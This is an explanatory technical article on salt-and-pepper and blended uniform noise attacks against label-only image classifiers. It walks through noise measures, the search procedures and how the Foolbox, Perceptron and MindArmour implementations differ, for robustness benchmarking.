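# Salt-and-pepper and blended uniform noise attacks on image classifiers that reveal only a label

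## What a label-only attacker can see, and how noise is measured

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. The salt-and-pepper noise attack and the blended uniform noise attack are two simple ways to make it give a different label. Both add random noise to the picture and increase the amount until the label changes. The salt-and-pepper attack turns random pixels black or white, while the blended attack mixes the whole picture with a picture of pure random values. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works, and just sends in a picture, reads the label and tries again.

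Researchers mostly use such attacks as baselines. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, for example, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested a new classifier of handwritten digits with salt-and-pepper noise alongside much stronger attacks. How much noise a classifier tolerates is easy to measure, but interpreting the result correctly is harder and depends on what the attacker can observe and how the noise is measured.

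### Pictures as lists of numbers

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most file formats use 8 bits per value, so each value runs from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), as Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran explain in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017). Dividing by 255 scales every value to between 0 and 1, so the smallest step an 8-bit file can record becomes 1/255, or about 0.004.

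Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a picture as a list of pixel values. For a picture of h by w pixels, the list has hw entries in grey and 3hw in colour. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so the difference between two pictures has a length.

A neural network computes one score from the list for each possible label. In the standard design, a last step called softmax turns the raw scores (the logits) into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the network's label is the one with the largest number. Online services don't always work this way. For a photograph of a gazelle, Google's service gave Hosseini and colleagues "Mammal" at 92%, "Gazelle" at 91% and "Vertebrate" at 90%. These scores add up to more than 100% because the service attaches several labels to one picture.

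An attacker learns much more from a query (one input sent and one output received) when the classifier returns scores along with the label. Suppose a network labels a photograph "tiger cat" with a score of 0.93, and a slight alteration lowers the score to 0.90. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the alteration helped and can push further in the same direction, but one who sees only labels gets "tiger cat" both times. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that searching with labels alone is hard because the label typically changes only when an input moves across or near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another.

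### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its real content is unchanged. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any label other than the original will do, and both noise attacks normally work this way. Successes should be counted only on pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. If it already mislabels a fifth of all the test pictures, an attacker "succeeds" on that fifth without changing anything, as Carlini and Wagner point out.

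Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by what the attacker has to know.

Gradient-based attacks need the most access to the model. The attacker must be able to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the model's loss with respect to every value in the picture. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each value and how strongly the loss will respond, so one calculation yields a harmful change to the entire picture.

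Score-based attacks don't need the model's internals. The attacker alters the input slightly and estimates the gradient from how the scores change. In transfer-based attacks, the attacker uses information about the training data to train a substitute model, then runs a gradient-based attack on the substitute. This relies on the finding that adversarial examples for one model often work on another. Decision-based attacks, which many authors call label-only or hard-label, need only the final decision, such as the top label. The two noise attacks are of this kind.

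NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, still names score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main classes of attack on a model whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, and it treats transfer attacks separately. *GuidedRay* (2026) defines the label-only setting as one in which each query returns the top label and the attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, logits, confidence scores or training data. *MLA-CoE* (2026) calls this the class of black-box attack that restricts the attacker most.

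An experimenter can also impose the restriction. When Brendel and colleagues tested Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet, its service returned a confidence score with each name. They gave their attack only the name, such as "Pepsi" or "Verizon".

One advantage of a decision-based attack is that gradient masking does not affect it, because it uses no gradients. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker, although small harmful perturbations still exist. For instance, a network whose outputs have saturated near 0 and 1 can have gradients close to zero, which stalls a gradient-based attack. Adding randomness inside the model disturbs score-based attacks in a similar way, because the attacker can no longer tell a real shift in the scores from a random one. When Brendel and colleagues were writing, several claims of robustness had collapsed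 because masking had defeated the weak attacks used to test the models without making the models any more robust.

### Measuring the noise

Three measures of size are in common use, and Carlini and Wagner define all three on the 0–1 scale. The L0 size is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered picture. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the two pictures' lists of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value.

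An example with four grey pixels shows how the measures of noise differ. Each pixel starts at 0.5, halfway between black and white. One alteration turns the first pixel white and leaves the others unchanged. Another raises two pixels by 0.25 and lowers the other two by 0.25.

| | One pixel turned white | All four pixels moved |
|---|---|---|
| New values | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 |
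| L0 size | 1 | 4 |
| L2 size | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ size | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two alterations are equal in L2, but the second is four times as large in L0 and half as large in L∞. The first resembles salt-and-pepper noise, which changes some pixels drastically, and the second resembles blended noise, which changes nearly all of them moderately. A claim that one attack needs "less noise" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. The choice of measure also affects how robust a classifier appears. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that a model can resist changes spread over the whole input and still be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

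L0 can be counted in two ways for colour images, where each pixel has three values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its values differs. Other authors count each value separately, which can make L0 up to three times as large for the same change. Here, L0 means the number of changed pixels.

Many networks take colour inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels and d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the picture is a uniform mid-grey, with every value at 0.5, equally far from black and white. (In an 8-bit file 0.5 falls between 127 and 128, but the rounding is too small to matter.) Turning one pixel white changes three values by 0.5 each, for an L2 size of √(3 × 0.25), or about 0.87. Moving every value by the smallest 8-bit step, 1/255, gives √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. So a change too faint to notice can have a larger L2 size than a visible white dot. The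 largest possible change to this picture moves every value to 0 or 1, for an L2 size of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194.

Some authors, including Brendel and colleagues, instead report the mean squared distance, which is the L2 size squared and then divided by d. Multiplying by d and taking the square root gives back the L2 size, so a mean squared distance of 0.0001 on a picture with 150,528 values is an L2 size of about 3.9.

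### Foolbox and the smallest noise that works

The two attacks owe their present form to Foolbox, a Python library from a University of Tübingen group that overlaps with the team behind *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained that code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to one machine-learning framework, and that implementations of the same attack often differed in details that made their results incomparable. Their library supplied more than fifteen attacks behind a common interface. The user provides a model, a criterion for success (by default, that the predicted class differs from the original) and a distance measure, and each attack then tries to find the smallest perturbation that meets the criterion.

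The 2017 description includes two decision-based attacks that add noise, one salt-and-pepper and the other uniform, and each searches for the smallest amount that fools the classifier. Foolbox's current documentation lists a separate attack that mixes the picture with a noise image instead of adding noise on top of it. This attack is also the default way to find a starting point for the Boundary Attack, a stronger label-only method that begins with a large perturbation and gradually reduces it. The library now changes slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a page in a catalogue of open-source software, lists version 3.3.4, from about 2024, as the newest.

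A library built to measure robustness might seem to have little use for attacks this crude. The reason for including them lies in what an attack can prove. For a given picture x there is some smallest change that alters the label. Call its size ρ(x):

ρ(x) = the minimum size of δ such that the classifier gives x + δ a different label from x.

Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average of ρ(x) over many pictures, but acknowledge that finding ρ(x) exactly is close to impossible in practice. An attack finds one change that works, and the size of that change, s, is an upper bound on ρ(x), the distance to the decision boundary. The attack may have missed a smaller change. Ruling that out requires a proof that no change below a certain size can succeed, and such proofs are much harder to carry out than attacks.

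Since every attack can only overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes a label, it is best to run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest perturbation found for each picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that salt-and-pepper noise changes a label at an L2 size of 60, blended noise at 45 and a gradient-based attack at 0.3. The estimate is 0.3, and the noise results don't change it. Now suppose the model masks its gradients and the gradient-based attack fails. The blended attack still gives a loose but valid upper bound of 45, whereas the gradient-based attack alone would make the model look immune. Adding a weak attack never makes the estimate worse and requires only more queries.

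Schott and colleagues followed this rule in 2018, choosing the best attack for each combination of picture and model. Scionis and colleagues have since built a formal benchmark on it, in which the smallest distance that any attack in a pool achieves on each picture defines an "attack frontier". They warn that testing with a single weak attack overstates robustness, so a high score alone may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

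Where exact computation is feasible, researchers can measure how far the distances found by good attacks exceed the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that on one very small network the true minimum was in many instances 30% or 40% below the best result of an iterative gradient-based attack, which had settled in a local minimum. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with an exact solver and found that the pool's distances were on average about 4% too high for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 2% too high for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so the improvement can't be credited to pooling alone. Random noise gives a much looser upper bound on the minimum than the attacks in either study.

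### When a changed label is an error

Neither noise procedure checks whether the picture is still recognizable. Enough noise hides the original completely, and a classifier that then changes its label has made no mistake. Brendel and colleagues use "adversarial" to mean only that the perturbed input meets the chosen criterion, and they note that the new decision might make perfect sense to a person. Hosseini and colleagues aim to make the service return different output while a human observer would still perceive the original content. An attack's success rate, the share of pictures whose label it changes, is hard to interpret without the noise size that the tester allowed, because with no limit it can approach 100% on any classifier.

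Carlini and Wagner say that no size measure perfectly matches how people judge similarity, so the only direct evidence of when a picture becomes unrecognizable comes from showing noisy pictures to people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did this with added uniform noise in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. Five observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a masking pattern, and chose among 16 categories. Three networks classified pictures with the same noise. Without noise, the network VGG-16 classified 89.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. At a noise width of 0.1, VGG-16 fell to 44.0%, while people fell only to 75.1%. By a width of 0.6, two of the networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, labeled nearly every picture "bottle".

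Over a range of noise levels, people mostly recognised the object and these networks mostly did not, so a changed label in that range is a genuine error. The range may be wider or narrower for newer classifiers, since all three networks date from 2015 or earlier. The human figures are probably low, because people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and would likely do better with more time.

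## The salt-and-pepper noise attack, step by step

The salt-and-pepper attack combines a method for making noise of a chosen strength with a search for the lowest strength that changes the label. Programs make the noise in nearly the same way but search differently, so two programs can report different amounts of noise for the same picture and classifier.

### Making the noise

The strength of the noise is its density, p, which is the probability that the noise replaces a given pixel. On the 0–1 scale, a pixel with value x

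- becomes 0 (black, the "pepper") with probability p/2,
- becomes 1 (white, the "salt") with probability p/2,
- stays at x with probability 1 − p.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which engineers also call impulse noise, has uses besides attacks. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper*, a documentation page for a library that distorts pictures to train classifiers, gives the same definition but lets the user change the balance of salt and pepper. The default densities run from 0.01 to 0.06, while an attack can raise the density to 1, which leaves nothing of the original picture.

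Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019) shows how a program produces the noise. The file is part of Perceptron, Baidu's set of robustness tests, and preserves the design of older Foolbox versions. For each pixel, the program draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is below p/2, the program subtracts the full range of values from the pixel (1 on the 0–1 scale, 255 in an 8-bit file). If u is at least 1 − p/2, it adds the full range. It then clips the result, raising anything below the permitted minimum to the minimum and lowering anything above the maximum to the maximum. Since every pixel starts within the range, the altered pixels always become exactly black or exactly white.

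At p = 0.20 the two thresholds are 0.10 and 0.90. Four grey pixels might then fare as follows:

| Original value | Draw u | Before clipping | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.07 | −1 | 0 |

The last pixel was already black, so replacing it with black changed nothing. The fraction of pixels that change can therefore be lower than the noise density. In an image of a white handwritten digit on a black background, much of the pepper has no effect.

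Baidu's program calls the density "epsilon", which can mislead. Its comments also describe the densities as standard deviations, but the code uses them as probabilities.

### One draw per pixel or one per colour value

For a colour pixel, the program can draw u once for all three values or separately for each. Baidu's program draws once per pixel, so every affected pixel turns pure black or pure white. With separate draws, the noise can corrupt some channels of a pixel and leave others intact, as NVIDIA explains in the documentation for its noise generator. A mid-grey pixel turns light red if its red value changes to 1 while green and blue stay at 0.5, and the picture fills with coloured specks.

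Drawing separately for each colour channel changes many more pixels than drawing once per pixel. With separate draws, the noise misses a pixel only if it misses all three of its values, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. At p = 0.10 that is 0.729, so the noise touches 27% of the pixels instead of 10%. On a mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels, about 13,600 pixels change instead of about 5,000. To touch only 10% of the pixels with separate draws, the density would have to be about 0.034.

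Both cases change about 15,000 values on average and have the same expected squared L2 size, but separate draws spread the changes over more pixels. Two results at "10% noise" are therefore comparable in L2, but they are comparable in L0, counted in pixels, only if both programs treat colour the same way.

In Foolbox 3, the across_channels setting controls whether the colour channels share the same noise, which they do by default. Another setting, channel_axis, identifies which dimension of the data holds the colours, since some frameworks store it first and others last. Foolbox tries to infer this from the model. If a user entered the wrong dimension, the program would share each draw along a whole row or column of pixels and produce stripes.

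### How large the noise is

The L2 size follows directly from the recipe. With probability p/2 a value drops from x to 0, and the squared change is x². With probability p/2 it rises to 1, and the squared change is (1 − x)². Otherwise the change is zero. The expected squared change is therefore

(p/2)(x² + (1 − x)²) for each value.

Adding this up over all d values gives the expected squared L2 norm of the noise. For an image of ordinary size, the square root of that sum is very close to the L2 norm of a typical draw.

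The mid-grey picture has 150,528 values, all at 0.5. Each value contributes (p/2)(0.25 + 0.25), or p/4, to the sum. At p = 0.10 the sum is 150,528 × 0.025, or about 3,763, and its square root is about 61.

| Density p | Pixels changed, on average | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 502 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 5,018 | 61 |
| 0.30 | 15,053 | 106 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 194 |

The L2 size of the noise grows with the square root of the density, so quadrupling the number of specks only doubles the L2 size. Cutting the density by 14% reduces it by only about 7%.

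Mid-grey is the best case for the attacker. A value of 0 or 1 contributes p/2 to the expected squared L2 size, twice as much as a mid-grey value. It changes half as often, but it moves by the full range when it does, so the squared change is four times as large. At p = 0.10, a picture made up entirely of 0s and 1s would have an L2 size of about 87. Every other picture with the same number of values falls between 61 and 87, and one whose values spread evenly from 0 to 1 comes to about 71.

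Older versions of Foolbox used mean squared distance by default, which divides by d. On that scale, the noise has an expected size between p/4 and p/2 whatever the dimensions of the picture, so a reported distance is easy to convert into a rough density. For example, a distance of 0.03 implies a density between 0.06 and 0.12.

The L∞ size is of little use for this attack. On the mid-grey picture, it rises to 0.5 as soon as one pixel turns black or white and stays there up to p = 1.

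### The search

Rauber and colleagues describe the search only as an internal line search for the smallest perturbation, which means that the program tries one noise level after another. Baidu's code contains the details:

1. Divide the range from 0 to an upper limit, which starts at 1, into equal steps.
2. Take the lowest density, draw fresh noise for the whole picture and make a candidate.
3. If the candidate is at least as far from the original as the best success so far, discard it without a query and move to the next density.
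4. Otherwise send the candidate to the classifier. If the label is unchanged, move to the next density.
5. If the label changes, keep the candidate, set the upper limit to 1.2 times its density and start a new pass from the bottom.

A pass also ends if it reaches the upper limit without a success. The limit then stays the same, and the next pass covers the same densities with new noise. The default is ten passes.

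The program can discard candidates in step 3 without querying the classifier because it generates the noise itself and can compute the distance locally.

Suppose the search uses 100 levels on the mid-grey picture. The first pass tries p = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and the label first changes at p = 0.30, after 30 queries. The new limit is 0.36, so the second pass covers 0 to 0.36 in steps of 0.0036. Suppose the label first changes at the 72nd level, where p = 0.2592. The L2 size falls from about 106 to about 99, and the next limit is 0.311. If the remaining eight passes find nothing better, each uses about 83 queries, because the search skips nearly all candidates above p = 0.2592 as too large. The search then takes roughly 770 queries in total, with all of the improvement in the first 102.

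The limit includes an extra 20% because, as a comment in the code explains, a higher density usually, but not always, means a larger perturbation, so a candidate slightly above the successful density could still be smaller. This hardly ever matters for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. At p = 0.30, the number of affected pixels is about 15,053, with a standard deviation of about 103, and raising the density to 0.36 adds about 3,000. Almost all candidates from the upper part of the range therefore stop at step 3, which uses computing time but no queries. The margin makes more sense for a small picture. With 28 × 28 pixels, the number at p = 0.30 is about 235, with a standard deviation of 13, and raising the density to 0.36 adds only 47.

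The code does not cap the limit on p, so if the first success comes at p = 1, the next pass runs up to p = 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The two thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.4, in the wrong order, and a draw between them triggers both the addition and the subtraction. These cancel, leaving a fifth of the pixels unchanged. Above p = 1 the noise gets weaker again, and the overshoot is harmless.

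The rule in step 3 matters more when several attacks run on the same picture. Rauber and colleagues describe how Foolbox stores the best result in an object that the user can pass from one attack to the next. If a gradient-based attack has already found a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.3, the salt-and-pepper search will discard every candidate that changes even one mid-grey pixel, since that pixel alone contributes 0.87. To measure how much salt-and-pepper noise a model tolerates, a tester has to start the attack with a fresh object.

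### Why finer steps find smaller noise

If the noise pattern stayed the same, a finer search would locate the critical density more precisely. Here it also tries more noise patterns, because the program draws new noise at every level. At p = 0.11, the program places all the specks anew instead of adding a few to those from p = 0.10, so only about 11% of the previously affected pixels are affected again.

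Every level is thus a new lottery ticket. Let s(p) be the probability that a random draw at density p changes the label of this particular picture. If the search has tried densities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ in one pass, the chance that it has had no success so far is

(1 − s(p₁)) × (1 − s(p₂)) × … × (1 − s(pₖ)).

Each factor is at most 1, and finer steps add factors to the product before the search reaches any given density. Making the steps ten times finer raises the product to roughly its tenth power.

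Suppose noise never changes the label when p is at most 0.10, and changes it in 1% of draws when p is between 0.10 and 0.20.

| Step | Draws between 0.10 and 0.20 | Chance of a success by p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

The search with the coarsest steps will most likely pass 0.20 and report a higher density. The search with the finest steps will typically stop near 0.11, since an outcome with a 1% chance takes about 100 draws on average to occur. The classifier and the picture are the same in all three rows. The finest search takes up to 2,000 queries to reach p = 0.20, compared with 20 for the coarsest. Hosseini and colleagues used still coarser steps of 5% against Google's service, limiting the search to at most 20 queries.

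Later passes make more draws at low densities. In the trace above, the first pass made 30 draws up to p = 0.30, while the second would make 83 over the same range.

The benefit of extra draws depends on the shape of s(p). If s(p) rises from 0 to 1 between p = 0.28 and p = 0.30, extra draws can lower the resulting density by at most 0.02. They help most when s(p) is small but above zero over a wide range of densities.

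The attack therefore reports the smallest noise that happened to work among many random draws, which is a poor measure of how the classifier handles typical noise of that density. In the example, the attack "breaks" the classifier at p = 0.11, but the classifier still gives the original label for 99 out of 100 noisy pictures at that density. Fixing p and measuring the share of errors is a better way to find out how a camera with faulty pixels would affect a classifier.

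### Settings and defaults

The number of draws depends on Foolbox's defaults, which have changed. *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation for version 1.8, lists defaults of 100 density levels and 10 repetitions of the search, and version 2.3 kept both. Version 3, a complete rewrite from about 2020, replaced them with a single setting for the number of steps, which has defaulted to 1,000 since version 3.0.0.

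| | Foolbox 1.8 and 2.3 | Foolbox 3 | Baidu's Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels or steps | epsilons = 100 | steps = 1000 | epsilons = 10000, capped at the number of pixels |
| Passes | repetitions = 10 | no setting | repetitions = 10 |
| Noise shared across colours | always | across_channels = True | always |
| Dimension holding the colours | no setting | channel_axis = None (inferred) | no setting |
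| Most queries per picture | 1,000 | 1,000, if each step sends one query | 100,000 at 224 × 224 pixels |

The older design reaches its maximum only if all ten passes fail, which means that even a picture of pure black and white specks must keep the original label. This is rare but possible, because some networks give nearly all heavily noisy pictures the same label, such as "bottle". A photograph of a bottle could then keep its label at every noise density.

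Baidu's cap limits the number of levels to the number of pixels in the image. A 28 × 28 image gets 784 levels, so each level adds one affected pixel on average. Finer steps would often produce candidates with the same number of affected pixels as the previous level. A 224 × 224 image gets the full 10,000 levels, and each adds about five affected pixels. Foolbox 1.8 uses 100 levels in its first pass, so at this size each adds about 500.

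Baidu also added a switch, abort_early, that ends the search at the first success. It is on by default, so the attack makes later passes with a lower limit and finer steps only if the user turns it off. With the switch on, the ten repetitions only give the attack more chances on a picture where a whole pass has failed.

Differences like these are why Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the Foolbox version and every setting they changed, along with the pictures, attacks, success criterion and distance measure. They also promised that the third part of a version number would change only for fixes that don't affect benchmark results, so that versions with the same first two parts would be comparable. The salt-and-pepper attack is a likely exception. In the release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the only entry for version 3.3.1, from about 2021, is a "serious bug fix" for this attack.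 The notes don't describe the bug, but comparing salt-and-pepper results from 3.3.0 or earlier releases of version 3 with later ones would be unwise.

### MindArmour's binary search

MindArmour, another library of attacks and defences, has an attack of the same name that works quite differently. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.salt_and_pepper_attack* (2019) uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible densities after every query. It starts at a total density of 0.5, then tries 0.25 if the label changes or 0.75 if it doesn't. After ten queries the remaining range is about 0.001 wide. The program repeats this search up to 100 times, for a maximum of 1,000 queries, but stops after the first round that contains a success. Most pictures should need only ten queries.

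Binary search is efficient when each density either always works or never does, but this isn't guaranteed when every attempt uses fresh noise. One failed draw at 0.5 restricts the rest of the round to higher densities, even if most draws at 0.4 would have worked. Binary search also makes few draws at low densities, so it will usually miss the rare successful patterns that a slowly rising search finds. It uses far fewer queries than the rising search, but should report larger noise when draws occasionally succeed over a wide range of densities.

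Huawei's program also generates the noise differently. It makes a separate random draw for every colour value, with no option to share draws. On the 0–1 scale, it sets on average half of the affected values to 1 and the other half to −1, which is outside the permitted range, and it doesn't clip them. It then passes the whole picture through a normalising function with the setting "l2". If that function divides the picture by its L2 length, as the name suggests, it changes every nonzero value, even those the noise left alone, so the rescaling might contribute as much as the specks to a changed label.

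## The blended uniform noise attack, step by step

The salt-and-pepper search makes new noise for every query. The blended uniform noise attack makes its noise first, keeps it, and varies only how much of it goes into the picture. The blending weight, ε, sets the share of noise in the mixture:

candidate = (1 − ε) · x + ε · n

Here x is the original image and n is a noise image of the same dimensions, with each value drawn independently and uniformly at random from the permitted range. The candidate is the original image at ε = 0 and pure noise at ε = 1.

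Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019) contains the whole procedure, which has two phases:

1. Draw a noise image and send it to the classifier. If it gets the same label as the original picture, throw it away and draw another, up to 1,000 times. Keep the first one that gets a different label.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and send the blend at each ε in turn, starting with the lowest. Stop at the first changed label.

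If the first phase finds a noise image that the classifier labels differently from the original picture, the attack always counts as a success, because at ε = 1 the second phase's candidate is that noise image.

### Finding a noise image with another label

The first phase often takes a single query, but it can take hundreds. According to a comment in Baidu's code, classifiers tend to put random noise images into the same class. If that class is the original picture's label, nearly every draw is useless. For example, if a network labels almost all heavy noise "bottle", the first noise image would probably work for a photograph of a tiger cat, but a photograph of a bottle might require a great many draws.

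A network probably returns the same label for different noise images because it computes weighted sums over small patches and combines them over the whole picture, and these sums differ little from one noise image to the next. The average brightness, for example, is 0.5 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0007. Compared value by value, two noise images of 224 × 224 pixels are far apart, with a typical L2 distance of about 158.

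Let q be the share of noise images that get a label other than the original. The attack needs 1/q draws on average, and the chance that 1,000 draws all fail is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. If q is 1%, the average is 100 draws, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is about 1 in 23,000. If q is 0.1%, that chance is 37%.

When that happens, Baidu's program prints a warning and continues with the last noise image it drew, even though that image has the original label. The second phase can still succeed if the line from the picture to the noise passes through a region with another label. For example, the label might change from "bottle" to "vase" at ε = 0.4 and back to "bottle" at ε = 0.8. If the label never changes, the program uses 11,000 queries without finding an adversarial image, since Baidu's default is 10,000 blending steps.

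Foolbox's *FAQ* explains that in older versions of the library, a failed attack returns no picture and an infinite distance. A single failure therefore makes the mean distance over all pictures infinite, while the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail. If the classifier mislabels a picture from the start, the program gives it a distance of 0 and doesn't run the attack.

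### One direction or a thousand?

The attack has few settings, and most of the confusion about it comes from their names.

| | Foolbox 1.8 | Foolbox 3 | Baidu's Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most noise images drawn | max_directions = 1000 | directions = 1000 | max_directions = 1000 |
| Blending steps | epsilons = 1000 | steps = 1000 | epsilons = 10000 |
| Measure of size | mean squared distance, set for the attack as a whole | distance = None (the user chooses) | no setting in the attack |
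| Most queries per picture | 2,000 | about 2,000, with one noise image kept | 11,000 |

In version 1.8, the code blends the picture along only one line, towards the first noise image that qualifies. The max_directions setting of 1,000 limits how many noise images the code tries while looking for that one, so raising it to a million would change nothing for most pictures. The documentation for that version describes the setting as the "Maximum number of random images to try". In version 3, the description of directions became "Number of random directions in which the perturbation is searched". The newer wording suggests that the program follows 1,000 different lines away from the picture and reports the best result, which the older code does not do.

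Version 3 almost certainly works the same way. A search along 1,000 lines with 1,000 steps each could take a million queries per picture. By default, Foolbox uses this attack to find a starting point for the Boundary Attack, which has a default limit of 25,000 steps. It would make little sense for the preparation to take 40 times as many steps as the attack itself.

The ambiguous wording also appears in research papers. In *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) ran this attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. They describe its three settings in the documentation's words but don't give the values they used, so a reader could easily assume the results are the best of many directions.

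The distance setting doesn't direct the search either. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a guide for programmers, explains that version 3 runs just once any attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, however many permitted noise sizes the user has listed. Foolbox then uses the distance to measure the result and compares that size with each permitted size. With an L2 distance and permitted sizes of 20 and 50, a blend of size 34 counts as a failure at 20 and a success at 50.

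Choosing another measure could hardly improve the search along a single line. Every value moves further from the original as ε grows, so the blend with the lowest ε is also the closest to the original in both L2 and L∞. The measure matters more when choosing among several results. The same guide describes a repeat method, which runs an attack a given number of times and returns the best result. A tester can use it to search along ten directions, for example.

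In version 1.8, "epsilons" sets the blending weights, but in version 3, the "epsilons" that a user passes to an attack are the permitted noise sizes. A value of 0.3 therefore meant a picture with 30% noise in version 1.8, while in version 3, with an L2 distance, it means a perturbation too small to see.

### How large the blended noise is

Subtracting the original from the candidate leaves ε(n − x), so the L2 size of the perturbation is

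ε · ‖n − x‖,

where ‖n − x‖ is the straight-line distance from the picture to the noise image. A uniform random value between 0 and 1 has an average of ½ and a variance of 1/12. The expected squared distance from a fixed value x is therefore

1/12 + (x − ½)².

For the mid-grey picture, the second term is zero and the sum over all 150,528 values is 12,544, whose square root is exactly 112. The typical L2 size of the perturbation is therefore 112ε, and with 1,000 steps the attack can locate the change of label to within an L2 distance of about 0.11. For a picture containing only 0s and 1s, the typical distance to the noise image is 224, so each step is twice as long. For a picture whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance is about 158.

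The size grows in proportion to ε, whereas the size of salt-and-pepper noise grows with the square root of its density. On the mid-grey picture, the two compare as follows:

| ε or p | L2 size, blended | L2 size, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 61 |
| 0.30 | 34 | 106 |
| 1 | 112 | 194 |

Each equal step in ε adds the same amount to the perturbation's L2 size, but equal steps in the salt-and-pepper density p add less and less. With 1,000 density levels, the first step jumps to an L2 size of 6.1 and the last adds about 0.1. The blended attack can therefore try much smaller perturbations. "10% noise" also means something very different for the two attacks. On this picture, a blend with weight ε has the same L2 size as salt-and-pepper noise with a density of ε²/3, so ε = 0.30 corresponds to p = 0.03.

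Results from older versions of Foolbox are usually mean squared distances. For a blending weight ε, this distance lies between ε²/12 and ε²/3, depending on the picture, so a reported distance of 0.0075 implies a blending weight between 0.15 and 0.30.

The finest steps have an effect only if the classifier accepts unrounded numbers, as a research model on the tester's own computer does. A service that takes 8-bit files receives rounded values. On the mid-grey picture, stored with every value at 128, a blend at ε = 0.003 changes no value by more than 0.4 on the 0–255 scale. Rounding removes the perturbation, so the first three of the 1,000 queries all contain the original picture.

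### Lost contrast plus added noise

Blending does two things to a picture at once. Rearranging the formula separates them:

(1 − ε)x + εn = x + ε(½ − x) + ε(n − ½).

The term ε(½ − x) moves every value towards mid-grey. Dark areas become lighter and light areas darker, so the picture loses contrast. The term ε(n − ½) is random noise with an average of zero, ranging from −ε/2 to ε/2. At ε = 0.30, four values might change like this:

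| Original x | Noise value n | Contrast term | Noise term | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.12 | +0.135 | 0.915 |

Before blending, the darkest and lightest values differ by 0.8. After blending, they would differ by 70% of that, or 0.56, on average over many noise images.

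Salt-and-pepper noise has the same average effect, although nothing in its recipe mentions contrast. Averaging over its three outcomes (unchanged, black or white) turns a value x into

(1 − p)x + p/2 = x + p(½ − x).

Blending with ε = p gives exactly this average. Averaging thousands of salt-and-pepper versions of a photograph at p = 0.30 would produce an image that looks like the average of thousands of blends at ε = 0.30. Both would look like the clean photograph with 70% of its original contrast.

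The two kinds of noise differ in how much the values vary randomly around that average. On the mid-grey picture at 0.30, the standard deviation of each value is about 0.27 for salt-and-pepper noise and 0.09 for blended noise. Salt-and-pepper noise therefore reaches a given L2 size with much less loss of contrast. On a picture whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a blend at ε = 0.30 has an L2 size of about 48, which salt-and-pepper noise reaches at p = 0.045. At that size, blending removes 30% of the picture's contrast, while salt-and-pepper noise removes only 4.5%.

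When blending changes a label, the cause may therefore be the loss of contrast rather than the noise. The share of each in the perturbation depends on the picture. A uniform grey picture has no contrast to lose, so the whole perturbation is noise. In a picture of pure black and white, the loss of contrast accounts for three quarters of the perturbation's squared L2 norm.

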